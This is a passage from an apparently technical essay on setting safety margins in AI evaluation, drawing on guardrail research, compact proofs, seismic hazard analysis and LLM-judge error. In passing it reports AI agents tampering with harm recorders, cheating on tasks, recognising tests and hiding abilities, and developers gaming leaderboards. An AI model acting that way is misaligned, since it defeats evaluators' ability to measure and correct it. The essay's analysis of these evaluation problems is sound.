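Once the true theory has the largest w, the inequality can hold only if h(true) ≤ h(cautious), so the cautious theory's prediction is an upper limit on the real risk. The result does not give the number of observations needed for the true theory to reach the largest w.

An agent that learns as it acts breaks the assumption of independence, because its past actions affect what it observes next. The second version uses a weaker fact. Let δ be the chance of error that the evaluator will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives. The limit then takes three steps:

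1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory survives the second step with probability at least 1 − δ. If it survives, the real risk is no higher than the result of the third step.

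If the true theory has a prior of 1% and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of error, α has to be below 0.0005. This is cautious, because a theory about 2,000 times less probable than its higher-ranked rivals combined can still block an action. The evaluator also has to assume a minimum for the true theory's prior, since nobody knows which theory is true.

One clear benefit of keeping improbable theories is that doing so could prevent an agent from tampering with the system that records harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system *records* harm. While the recorder works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If α is small enough, an agent under this rule keeps both theories and could avoid tampering even once, as long as the first theory counts tampering as harm.

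Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten levers up to 25 times, but a payoff above a set level makes the machine explode and ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories about what produces the payoffs. A program called a *guardrail* checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any whose estimated chance of harm is above a threshold.

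Across 10,000 games, the guardrail with α near zero blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages over all the theories. When the harm threshold was low enough, the averaging guardrail had no explosions at all. But averaging had an advantage in this game because the true theory was always on the list and the agent's starting probabilities were correct, and evaluators of a large language model can't count on either condition.

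The game also shows why a limit on each action needs its own safety margin. A guardrail that allows a 10% chance of an explosion at each step could allow a 93% chance of at least one explosion over 25 steps.

The guarantee applies only if the true theory was on the list with a prior above zero. This is a serious restriction for unmodelled behaviour, which by definition is missing from the evaluator's account. The worst case on the list can be milder than a danger nobody thought to include.

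*Scientist AI*, a later proposal from this line of research for an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals, includes a guardrail of this general kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the guardrail can reject questions with extremely improbable premises, since probabilities that depend on such premises may be undefined.

In the 2026 version of the design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail relies on one predicted probability, intended to approximate the average over theories, so the most alarming theory no longer sets the limit. The safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which should be rare if training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. This is close to a case for 3a over 9a, since it gives a reason to expect that the errors will not line up. The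 argument does not extend to today's chatbots, because training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Safety in this argument is also relative to what the available evidence supports, which may differ from the truth, and part of the system is specified only as a list of requirements.

### Noise that compounds inside a network

An evaluator can also assume the worst about a model's inner workings. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without running it on every possible input.

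Gross and colleagues began by working out how the networks do the task. A network attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. They treat whatever this explanation leaves out as noise, and their proof assumes the noise takes the values that would damage accuracy most. They call this *pessimal ablation*.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
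|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three parts and check each one | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, with cheaper approximations in two parts | 2 million | 28.3% |
| Use the full explanation, with a crude limit on the noise in one part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee is lower for the shorter proofs because they cover less of the network directly and use worst-case assumptions for more of it.

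Gross and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to a calculation that multiplies four matrices. In one network, after they removed the main patterns from each matrix, the leftover parts produced an error of less than 1.85, measured as the largest gap between two entries in a row. To avoid multiplying the matrices, they calculated an upper limit on the error using only the size of each leftover part. The four parts can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. If all four stretch the same direction most, the total stretch is about 30, and the gap could be as large as 43. A way of measuring each matrix that needed less computation gave a limit of 2,732, nearly 1,500 times the actual error.

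The actual gap is small because the directions do not line up. The researchers could not explain why without doing the full multiplication, so a shorter proof has to assume that they line up perfectly. Adding errors linearly makes the same assumption, but here the errors multiply, so the overestimate grows much faster.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the general rule for a network with many layers:

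limit after this layer = K × limit after the previous layer + new error in this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose every layer can double a difference and adds one unit of error. After ten layers the limit is 1,023 units. If the layers magnified nothing and their errors were independent, root-sum-square addition would give about 3.2 units.

The researchers applied the rule to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They explained its activity with a *crosscoder*, a tool that describes several layers at once using a shared set of features. This gave a meaningful limit within single layers of one type but not for the whole model, even though the model is tiny by current standards.

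Better explanations tighten the limits. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined, removing more of the structure from the four matrices and bounding the remainder more carefully lowered the limit from 43 to 5.67, about three times the real gap. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival explanations of networks trained on a task from abstract algebra, and the more complete explanation gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guarantees for pretrained transformers, but they cover only how attention behaves for inputs close to a chosen one.

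Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up, and they suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. These would probably give far more useful numbers, but they would require an assumption about how unexplained errors usually behave, which a worst-case proof is meant to avoid.

### Margins that forbid everything

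Critics of worst-case margins can object that a rule every model fails is no use for distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones. They can point to the most cautious guardrail in the simulated game, which blocked nearly every action, and to the weakest proof, which guaranteed almost no accuracy for networks that were almost always right.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related limit for filters on language model output. A filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. These may still be a tiny share of the total, and the proof gives no error rates. But according to the paper, blocking outputs can also create new risks.

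Bengio and colleagues put excessive caution first among the open problems in their 2024 paper, but they still prefer to "err on the side of prudence" in safety-critical decisions. The usual justification is that a developer who wrongly withholds a model can release it later, while a catastrophe may be permanent.

A simple calculation shows what this justifies. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to disaster, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit if it does not. Release is worthwhile on average only if p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, which means

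p < B / (B + L)

If the loss is 999 times the benefit, p has to be below 0.1%.

The much greater harm from one kind of error therefore supports a very strict threshold, but the calculation still uses an ordinary probability. An evaluator who trusts that probability can average over the rival explanations and apply the strict threshold to the result, as the simpler guardrail did in the game. Assuming the worst goes further and makes sense when the evaluator does not trust the weights given to those explanations. Distrust seems reasonable for a new model with no record of use and some sign that it recognises tests, but is much harder to defend for a model that has handled millions of similar requests under close monitoring.

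The reply also depends on the assumption that refusing does little harm, which is not always true. If people face a 2% risk of harm whatever a system does, a guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% will block every answer without making anyone safer. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues avoids this by comparing the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. For the 2024 guardrail, they suggested a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour to the agent. These demonstrations could supply evidence against theories that wrongly predict harm from safe actions, and the guardrail could then allow more of those actions.

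## The case for explaining the variation before setting the margin

A mentor's demonstrations would allow a narrower margin because they add information, even though the agent stays the same. More generally, the amount of unexplained variation depends on both how the system behaves and how much the evaluator knows about it. A margin based on all of that variation therefore includes an allowance for ignorance that further study could remove.

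Suppose an AI agent fails 10% of its runs. If the evaluator knows nothing else, the variance of the results is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and all of it is residual. The evaluator then notices that every failure comes from the 20% of tasks that need a web browser, on which the agent fails half the time. The residual variance is now 0.25 on the browser tasks and zero on the others, which averages 0.05, a 44% reduction without any change to the agent. A company that never gives the agent a browser could accept a much narrower margin, while one that uses it only for browsing would learn that the agent's failure rate is 50% instead of 10%.

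### Differences between sites counted as chance

The clearest precedent comes from earthquake engineering. Before building a nuclear plant, engineers estimate how often the ground at the site will shake harder than any given level. They combine the frequency of earthquakes on nearby faults with a ground-motion model, which predicts the shaking from the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the type of ground. The standard deviation of the model's errors is called *sigma*. It is measured on the logarithm of the shaking, so an error of one sigma means the actual shaking was higher or lower than predicted by a fixed factor.

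Few sites have records of many strong earthquakes, so modellers pool recordings from many places. Much of sigma then comes from differences between places, such as ground that amplifies shaking more than the model expects. Hazard analysts used the same sigma to describe how shaking at a single site would vary from one earthquake to the next. Treating variation across space as variation over time is called the *ergodic assumption*, and Anderson and Brune (1999) objected to it in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*. The rock between a fault and a site is the same in every earthquake, so its effect repeats. They used *aleatory* only for what changes from one earthquake to the next, and called the repeatable but unknown part *epistemic*.

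A site's own effect on earthquake shaking is a systematic error in predictions for that site. It looks like random error only in data pooled from many sites. An AI evaluator who treated differences between test items as variation between runs of one item would also be mistaking systematic error for random error.

In *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a later summary of their argument, Anderson and Brune show the effect on the hazard with a thought experiment. A fault 15 km from a site produces only magnitude 8 earthquakes, all of which shake the site equally hard, but nobody has yet measured how hard. An engineer wants a level that the shaking has only a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 earthquakes. The standard method treats each earthquake as a new draw from the whole spread of possible shaking. To keep the chance at 10% over 50 draws, the chance in each draw must be about 1 in 475,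 which gives a level of about 1.6 g (1.6 times the acceleration due to gravity). But if every earthquake is identical, there is only one draw, and the engineer needs only the level that it has a 10% chance of exceeding, which is about 0.87 g.

Under the standard method, the estimated maximum keeps rising as the period gets longer, so the overstatement matters most when the period is long compared with the time between earthquakes.

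Anderson and Brune also had physical evidence from precariously balanced rocks that still stand near the San Andreas fault in California. Brune estimated that about 0.4 g would topple one of them, 15 km from the fault. Hazard maps of the 1990s predicted shaking of 1.2 to 1.6 g near some faults about once in 2,475 years. Such rocks are around 10,000 years old and have survived many earthquakes, which suggests that the shaking stayed close to the average prediction each time.

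Anderson and Brune acknowledge other possible explanations. Researchers may have misjudged how much shaking topples a rock, or the largest earthquakes on that fault may be weaker at these distances than the models predict. A few rocks might also have survived because of a lucky location, though Anderson and Brune think this unlikely. The rocks are therefore stronger evidence that the maps were too high at those sites than that the ergodic assumption caused the error. Anderson and Brune guessed that the true aleatory sigma for large earthquakes was below 0.15, and said it would take experiments to find out.

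### What site-specific studies found

Separating the repeatable effects requires many recordings at each site. *Non-Ergodic Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* (Walling and Abrahamson, 2012) reports results from Taiwan, where 84 sites each had recordings of at least 20 earthquakes. The table gives the paper's values of sigma and, calculated from them, how far the shaking could exceed the typical prediction.

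| Repeatable effects removed | Sigma | Level that 1 earthquake in 20 exceeds | Level that 1 in 740 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.733 | 3.3 times typical | 9.0 times typical |
| Site | 0.619 | 2.8 times | 6.4 times |
| Site, path and source region | 0.458 | 2.1 times | 4.0 times |

Removing all three effects cuts the multiple by about a third in the first case and by more than half in the second, so engineers who design for very rare events benefit most. According to *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2021), the largest part of the reduction in Taiwan came from removing the effect of the waves' path through the rock.

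Studies elsewhere found reductions of a similar size. *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021) reports a sigma 30% to 35% smaller than in the corresponding standard models. According to *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021), models that remove only the site's effect typically reduce the variance by about 30%, which amounts to a 16% reduction in sigma. The studies support Anderson and Brune's argument that much of sigma is repeatable, but the 0.458 left in Taiwan is three times their guess of 0.15. The Taiwan result doesn't test that guess directly, because the largest earthquake in the data had a magnitude of only 6.3.

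Removing the repeatable effects from sigma can raise the hazard as well as lower it, because those effects are then added to the prediction for each site, and some sites shake harder than average. In trials for California, Abrahamson, Al Atik and Bozorgnia (2020) found in *Use of Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Models for the National Hazard Maps* that the shaking expected once in 2,500 years could rise or fall by a factor of two.

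Suppose a site shakes d times as hard as the regional average. The site-specific estimate is higher than the standard one up to z standard deviations above typical, where

z = ln(d) / (old sigma − new sigma)

With the Taiwan figures and d equal to 2, z is about 2.5. The site-specific estimate is then lower only for levels that at most 1 earthquake in 170 exceeds. A standard margin could therefore be too narrow at this site even if it is wider than necessary on average.

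### Adding the uncertainty back

Engineers can count on a smaller sigma only if they know the site's own effect. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization in a Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Analysis*, divide the variance into three parts:

total variance = variance between earthquakes + variance between sites + remaining variance at one site

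An engineer who has estimated the effect of a particular site may leave the variance between sites out of sigma, but the analysis must then allow for the uncertainty in that estimate and in the smaller sigma. If nobody has taken measurements at the site, the variance removed from sigma comes back as uncertainty about the site's effect, and the mean hazard should hardly change. Keeping the variance between sites in sigma and also adding a separate allowance for the site counts the same uncertainty twice.

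Lavrentiadis and colleagues suggest checking that the aleatory and epistemic parts together are about as large as the original sigma, at least where there are plenty of data, because relabelling variation as repeatable adds no information.

Walling and Abrahamson calculated the effect for an example site with four nearby faults. Under the ergodic assumption, the 90th-percentile estimate of how often shaking would exceed 0.4 g was 1.4 times the 10th-percentile estimate. Dropping the assumption without any local data left the mean hazard unchanged but raised that ratio to 19.9. With two earlier observations from each earthquake source and a well-measured site effect, the ratio was 6.6. Without local data, a margin based on the mean would have stayed the same, and one based on the 90th percentile would have grown. Wooddell, Kuehn and Donahue (2020), in *Implementing Non-Ergodic GMMs in Probabilistic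 Seismic Hazard Analysis*, also found a wider range in trials for the San Francisco Bay Area, but the mean differed too.

This is consistent with the thought experiment, even though the estimate there fell from 1.6 g to 0.87 g before anyone had measured anything. The thought experiment concerns the chance of at least one exceedance over many earthquakes, whereas the mean hazard is an average rate. Repeatable effects concentrate the exceedances at a few sites without changing their average number. Similarly, if an AI agent has an independent 1% chance of failure in every run, a user who repeats a task 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the agent instead always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, that chance is 1%. The expected number of failures across all users is the same in both cases.

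Measuring a site can also reveal new uncertainties. Aristizabal, Bard and Beauval (2022), in *Site-Specific PSHA*, compared several methods at a well-studied valley in Greece, where soft soil lies over hard rock. The generic method, which describes a site by the stiffness of its top 30 metres, underestimated moderate shaking near the valley's resonant frequency. A more detailed method gave unrealistically high values for very rare shaking because it ignored how soil behaves under strong motion. The disagreement between methods added enough uncertainty that it could cancel the benefit of a smaller sigma, and Aristizabal and colleagues consider it "unrealistic to promise a systematic reduction" from site-specific studies. They suspect that generic estimates may understate the uncertainty, in which case some of the original margins were too narrow.

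Rodriguez-Marek and Ake's *Documentation Report for SSHAC Level 2*, prepared for the US nuclear regulator, gives some support to this concern. At two example sites, the uncertainty in how the ground responds was at least as large as the uncertainty in the earthquake sources and the ground-motion models.

### From pessimistic assumptions to best estimates

The nuclear industry made a similar change in how it analyses the plants themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a comparison of five industries. In a deterministic safety analysis, engineers choose a limited list of severe accidents, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and assume the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The plant passes if, for example, the fuel stays below a fixed temperature. The pessimistic assumptions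 serve as the safety margin, and the analysis gives no probabilities.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced a different method on a large scale. It used event trees, which branch forward from a first fault to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The method gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that analysts had struggled to anticipate with deterministic methods. Analysts now estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged, how likely the damage would be to release radioactivity, and what harm the release would do. They use realistic values instead of pessimistic ones and report the uncertainty separately.

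A single pessimistic figure doesn't show how much of it is caution. Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale of risk analyses. The lower levels identify a hazard and its worst case, and higher levels give a best estimate and then a full probability distribution, which still mixes chance with ignorance. The top level separates the two by drawing several risk curves, whose spread shows how unsure the analysts are. Site-specific earthquake studies produce results of this kind.

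Nuclear regulators still require worst-case analysis alongside best estimates. The other industries also combine fixed requirements with probabilities, in different proportions.

| Industry | Fixed requirements or severity-based methods | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a list of severe accidents | Estimating the frequency and consequences of core damage |
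| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ranking hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score weaknesses by severity, largely leaving likelihood aside | Simulating financial losses |
| Finance | Banks must pass stress tests with fixed scenarios | Estimating losses at a stated confidence level |
| Submarines | The builder must supply verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight | Mainly assessing new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

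The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. The same objection applies to an AI evaluator's explanation of a residual, since a safety margin based on that explanation is only as reliable as the evidence for the explanation.

### Causal pathways and provable components

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to adopt a similar mixture. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, because it leaves out who would use the capability, against what target and with what result. Developers should first map the causal pathways from a hazard to a harm, then estimate the probability and severity of each step. One formula they cite multiplies three probabilities:

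P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

A margin on the capability score alone has to cover everything the evaluator doesn't know about the other two factors. Estimating them separately shows which one contributes most of the uncertainty.

With few past incidents to supply the numbers, much of the estimate depends on expert judgement. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated the chance that attackers with such a model would complete a particular step of an attack. This converts a test score into a probability, but the result includes the experts' biases. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured procedures to limit bias, and warn that people tend to give precise-looking numbers too much weight.

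They also criticise existing estimates for ignoring dependence between events. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attacks. But if one attack in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats both, and each safeguard still fails once in 100 overall, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. *Bayesian networks* can represent this dependence. They are diagrams of events and their causes, in which the probability of each event depends on whether its causes have occurred.

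Another kind of dependence arises when attackers learn from failure. A hundred failed phishing attempts can help an attacker design the next one, so treating every attempt as independent understates the chance of an eventual success. In both examples, modelling the risk better leads to a wider margin.

Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of the gravest harms must be zero and that developers should have to prove it. They accept that such proof isn't possible with current models, which can find ways around safety rules and have too many possible behaviours for anyone to list the credible accidents. Nobody can directly test a catastrophe such as loss of control over an AI system, either. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with components that developers can prove are safe, and into methods of interpreting existing models.

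The comparison with other industries doesn't support a standard of zero. Aircraft must be able to climb after losing one engine, but the requirement doesn't cover losing two, which may still cause a crash. Proofs about neural networks are also at an early stage. The compact proofs, for example, were for very small transformers. Provable components are a reasonable aim for research, but they can't yet justify a narrower margin for a large language model.

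### How well the precedent transfers to AI

Unlike seismologists, AI evaluators can repeat a test whenever they like. In Taiwan, researchers had to wait for at least 20 earthquakes at each site, whereas an evaluator can run the same model on the same task 20 times in a day. METR suspects that the wording of tasks influences cheating, and evaluators could test this by running each version of a task many times. If rewording the tasks stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating, the three ways of scoring its cheating runs would give the same time horizon.

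But an explanation can fit the test results without being true. If an evaluator fits a linear model with k irrelevant factors to n results, the factors will on average appear to explain k/(n − 1) of the variance. With 101 results and 30 irrelevant factors, that is 30%, as much as seismologists typically explain by accounting for the effect of a site. Checking the explanation on test items not used to develop it would expose the mistake. But those items are still of the same kind, so the explanation could fail when people use the AI model for other work.

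Seismologists face a version of this problem too. Lavrentiadis and colleagues note that most recordings in a widely used California data set come from earthquakes of magnitude 3 to 5, at distances of 20 to 200 km. Around San Francisco Bay, the main danger is often an earthquake above magnitude 7 on a fault less than 10 km away. Modellers use physics to extrapolate to such earthquakes. They can also assume that neighbouring places have similar effects on ground shaking. A simple model of California on a 5 km grid has about 60,000 unknown effects and at most about 10,000 recordings to estimate them from. With the assumption that neighbouring effects are similar, modellers only need to estimate about ten numbers that control how the effects vary.

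AI evaluators have no comparable theory of how a language model's behaviour changes outside the tested range, and no agreed measure of the distance between two tasks. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model's outputs in a laboratory can give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. The problem is worse if the model recognises tests. Unlike the ground at a site, which does not respond to a seismometer, such a model may behave differently when tested, so an explanation of its behaviour under test may not apply anywhere else.

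AI models also change much faster than sites do. A measurement of a site's effect should remain useful for decades, but a developer may replace or retrain a model within months. An evaluator is then in a similar position to an engineer with no local recordings, and has to add back the uncertainty that earlier tests removed unless there is evidence that the old explanation still holds.

Some knowledge of the variation might carry over from one AI model to the next. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues studied a proposed nuclear site in South Africa, which had no recordings of strong shaking. They could still use an estimate of the variation within a site from elsewhere, because that variation is fairly constant across regions. AI evaluators could check whether the variation left after accounting for known factors is similarly constant across models. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk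 models continuously as new test results and incidents come in. They expect updating to become less effective if AI models routinely hide their abilities in tests, or if the tests become too easy to measure what new models can do.

An evaluator can limit the damage from a false explanation by checking how well it predicts failures in a sample of real use. Suppose that knowing whether a task needs a browser reduces the residual variance by 44% in tests but by only 10% in that sample. The margin should then reflect the 10% reduction, and only while the model and its users stay much the same.

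## How random and systematic error are separated

Checking an explanation against a sample of real use requires scoring the failures in that sample correctly. In large evaluations, another AI model usually does the scoring, and its mistakes become part of the unexplained variation. An evaluator therefore has to examine the measuring procedure before drawing conclusions about the model under test.

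### What each kind of repetition reveals

Evaluators separate sources of error by changing one part of the procedure and keeping the rest the same. Suppose a model has answered 100 dangerous requests and a judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Sending the saved answers to the judge again shows how often its verdicts vary by chance. Asking the model for new answers adds the model's variation. Neither rerun will show whether the judge is consistently too strict.

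In a *crossed design*, every judge scores every answer. If three judges flag 4, 7 and 13 of the same 100 answers, the differences must come from the judges, apart from the chance variation that reruns have already measured. If each judge had scored a different 100 answers, the evaluator could not have told a strict judge from a bad batch. The design also shows where judges disagree over particular answers, which their totals can hide, since two judges can each flag seven answers with none in common. Statisticians call this kind of disagreement an *interaction* between item and judge. An evaluator can also cross the wording of the judges' instructions, by having every answer scored under every wording.

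A crossed design can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make. If all three accept a harmful answer because it is politely worded, they agree but are all wrong. To find that mistake, the evaluator needs a *reference answer*, a verdict from a source they trust more than the judges, such as an answer key or a panel of human experts.

| What the evaluator does | Error it reveals | Error that stays hidden |
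|---|---|---|
| Reruns one judge on the same answers | Chance variation in that judge's verdicts | Anything that repeats in every run |
| Has every judge score every answer | Differences between judges | Mistakes that all the judges share |
| Tries several wordings of the instructions | Sensitivity to wording | Faults common to all the wordings |
| Compares verdicts with reference answers | Mistakes that the judges share | Mistakes in the reference answers |

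Some published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns. Those for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, are based on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, and the intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

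### Total evaluation error

Messing calls the combined uncertainty from every stage of the procedure *total evaluation error*. The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by human raters. It describes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item + prompt wording + temperature + judge + interactions + leftover error + rerun noise

The interactions cover pairs, such as item and judge. The evaluator runs a small crossed pilot study and fits this model to the results, which gives a variance component for each source. A *projection formula* then predicts how precise a larger study would be. Leaving out two terms for temperature, it is

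variance of the average = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × prompt)/(N × V) + σ²(item × judge)/(N × M) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(V × M) + σ²(leftover)/(N × V × M) + σ²(rerun)/(N × V × M × K)

for N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and K runs of each combination. The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws that the study averages over. More items therefore shrink only the terms with N in them. With one judge and one wording, the judge and prompt terms stay the same size however many items the evaluator adds.

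The usual standard error leaves those terms out, so its interval keeps narrowing around the result from one judge and wording. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time, although coverage was reasonable with 100 matches. The target was the average over three judges and five wordings, so the simulation tests whether one judge and wording represent that average, but doesn't test whether the average is right. Averaging over judges and wordings also raised agreement with the votes of the site's users, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers on a five-point scale and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner.

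Messing treats items and wordings as random factors and judges as fixed, since evaluators usually pick judges on purpose. But the projection still includes a term for judges, because the evaluator could have picked others. If only the chosen panel matters, this makes the intervals too wide. In Messing's simulations, intervals meant to contain the panel's figure 95% of the time did so 99% to 100% of the time.

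The method also requires all the wordings to measure the same thing, and deciding whether they do takes judgement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded that wording because it changed the answer format. Including it and scoring the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

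### Judges on the AILuminate test

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate speech and self-harm. Messing gave 36 of its demonstration prompts to Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three AI judges then scored the 141 prompt-answer pairs that remained after Messing dropped three refusals. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most of the variation came from borderline answers.

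| Source of variance in the average score | Share | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% | More judges |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% | More items |
| Disagreement between judges over particular items | 16.7% | More judges or more items |
| Judges responding differently to the wording | 12.4% | More judges or more wordings |
| All other sources | 6.3% | Depends on the source |

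On these figures, adding items could remove at most 44% of the variance and so reduce the standard error by no more than a quarter. Doubling the number of items would reduce it by about 10%, and doubling the number of judges by about 20%. Messing also priced 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and running every combination eight times would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

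The three judge-related sources made up 73% of the variance, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge, so no single judge was responsible for the result. But three judges are very few for estimating how much judges differ. If they were a random sample from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. The percentages also describe Messing's own panel, not the evaluator MLCommons uses for its published grades. Because each item is one saved answer, the reruns measure random variation in the judges' verdicts but not in the model's answers. The paper discloses that MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work.

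In the safety test and a second application, which labels political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected errors are 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. If the same factors applied to a model that fails 7% of 400 independent items, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 9.1% to between 11.5% and 14.0%, and the model would no longer pass a 10% threshold.

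Developers can also exploit a test that uses only one judge and one wording. Before Meta launched Llama 4, Chatbot Arena tested 27 private variants, and only the best score was published. Messing calculates that picking the best of 27 would raise a score by 56 points on the Elo scale (the rating scale used in chess) with a single AI judge and wording, but by 32 points after averaging over three judges and five wordings. A developer could similarly choose whichever judge reports the fewest safety failures, unless the panel of judges is fixed before the test.

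### Mistakes that judges share

Averaging over judges removes only the part of their error that differs between them. For a panel of M judges,

error of the panel = shared error + average of the M individual errors

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first, which is the error all judges share. This shared error doesn't appear in Messing's variance components either, because it shifts every judge's score by the same amount. Messing therefore describes total evaluation error as a measure of reliability, and says that showing a judge is correct requires outside evidence.

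*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes: Correlated Errors Undermine LLM Evaluation Panels* (2026) measured the shared part of the judges' error on items with known answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

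The average correlation between the judges' errors, r, was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges, the effective number is 2.18. It cannot exceed 1/r, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a weaker correlation for a different panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the same ten were equivalent to 2.89. In one example with ten votes on each of 100 pairs of answers, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a difference of 2.03 standard errors, which would count as significant, but the difference fell to 1.52, below the threshold for significance, when each pair was treated as one observation. Judges from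 the same model family shared more errors on one of the data sets, but using different families, prompts or training runs did not eliminate shared errors.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Once human reviewers have scored a sample, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the rest of its verdicts. Let θ be the model's true failure rate and p the share of answers that the judge flags. Let d be the judge's *detection rate*, the share of real failures it flags, and f its *false-alarm rate*, the share of acceptable answers it flags. Then

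p = d × θ + f × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (d − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction this way. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and medical researchers use it for screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates and notes that it requires d to be larger than f, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

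The judge in the opening example missed 30% of failures and raised no false alarms, so dividing the measured rate by 0.7 was enough to correct it. Suppose the judge also flags 2% of acceptable answers. A model with a true failure rate of 10% then has a measured rate of 8.8%, and the correction becomes (0.088 − 0.02) / 0.68, which gives 10%. But a model with a true rate of 1% has a measured rate of 2.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error changes direction when the true rate is f / (f + 1 − d), where f is the false-alarm rate and d is the share of failures the judge detects. Here that is about 6%. Below that rate, false alarms outnumber missed failures and the model looks worse than it is, while above it the model looks safer than it is.

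The correction removes a systematic error but adds random error, because the evaluator has only estimated d and f. In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues give the approximate standard error as

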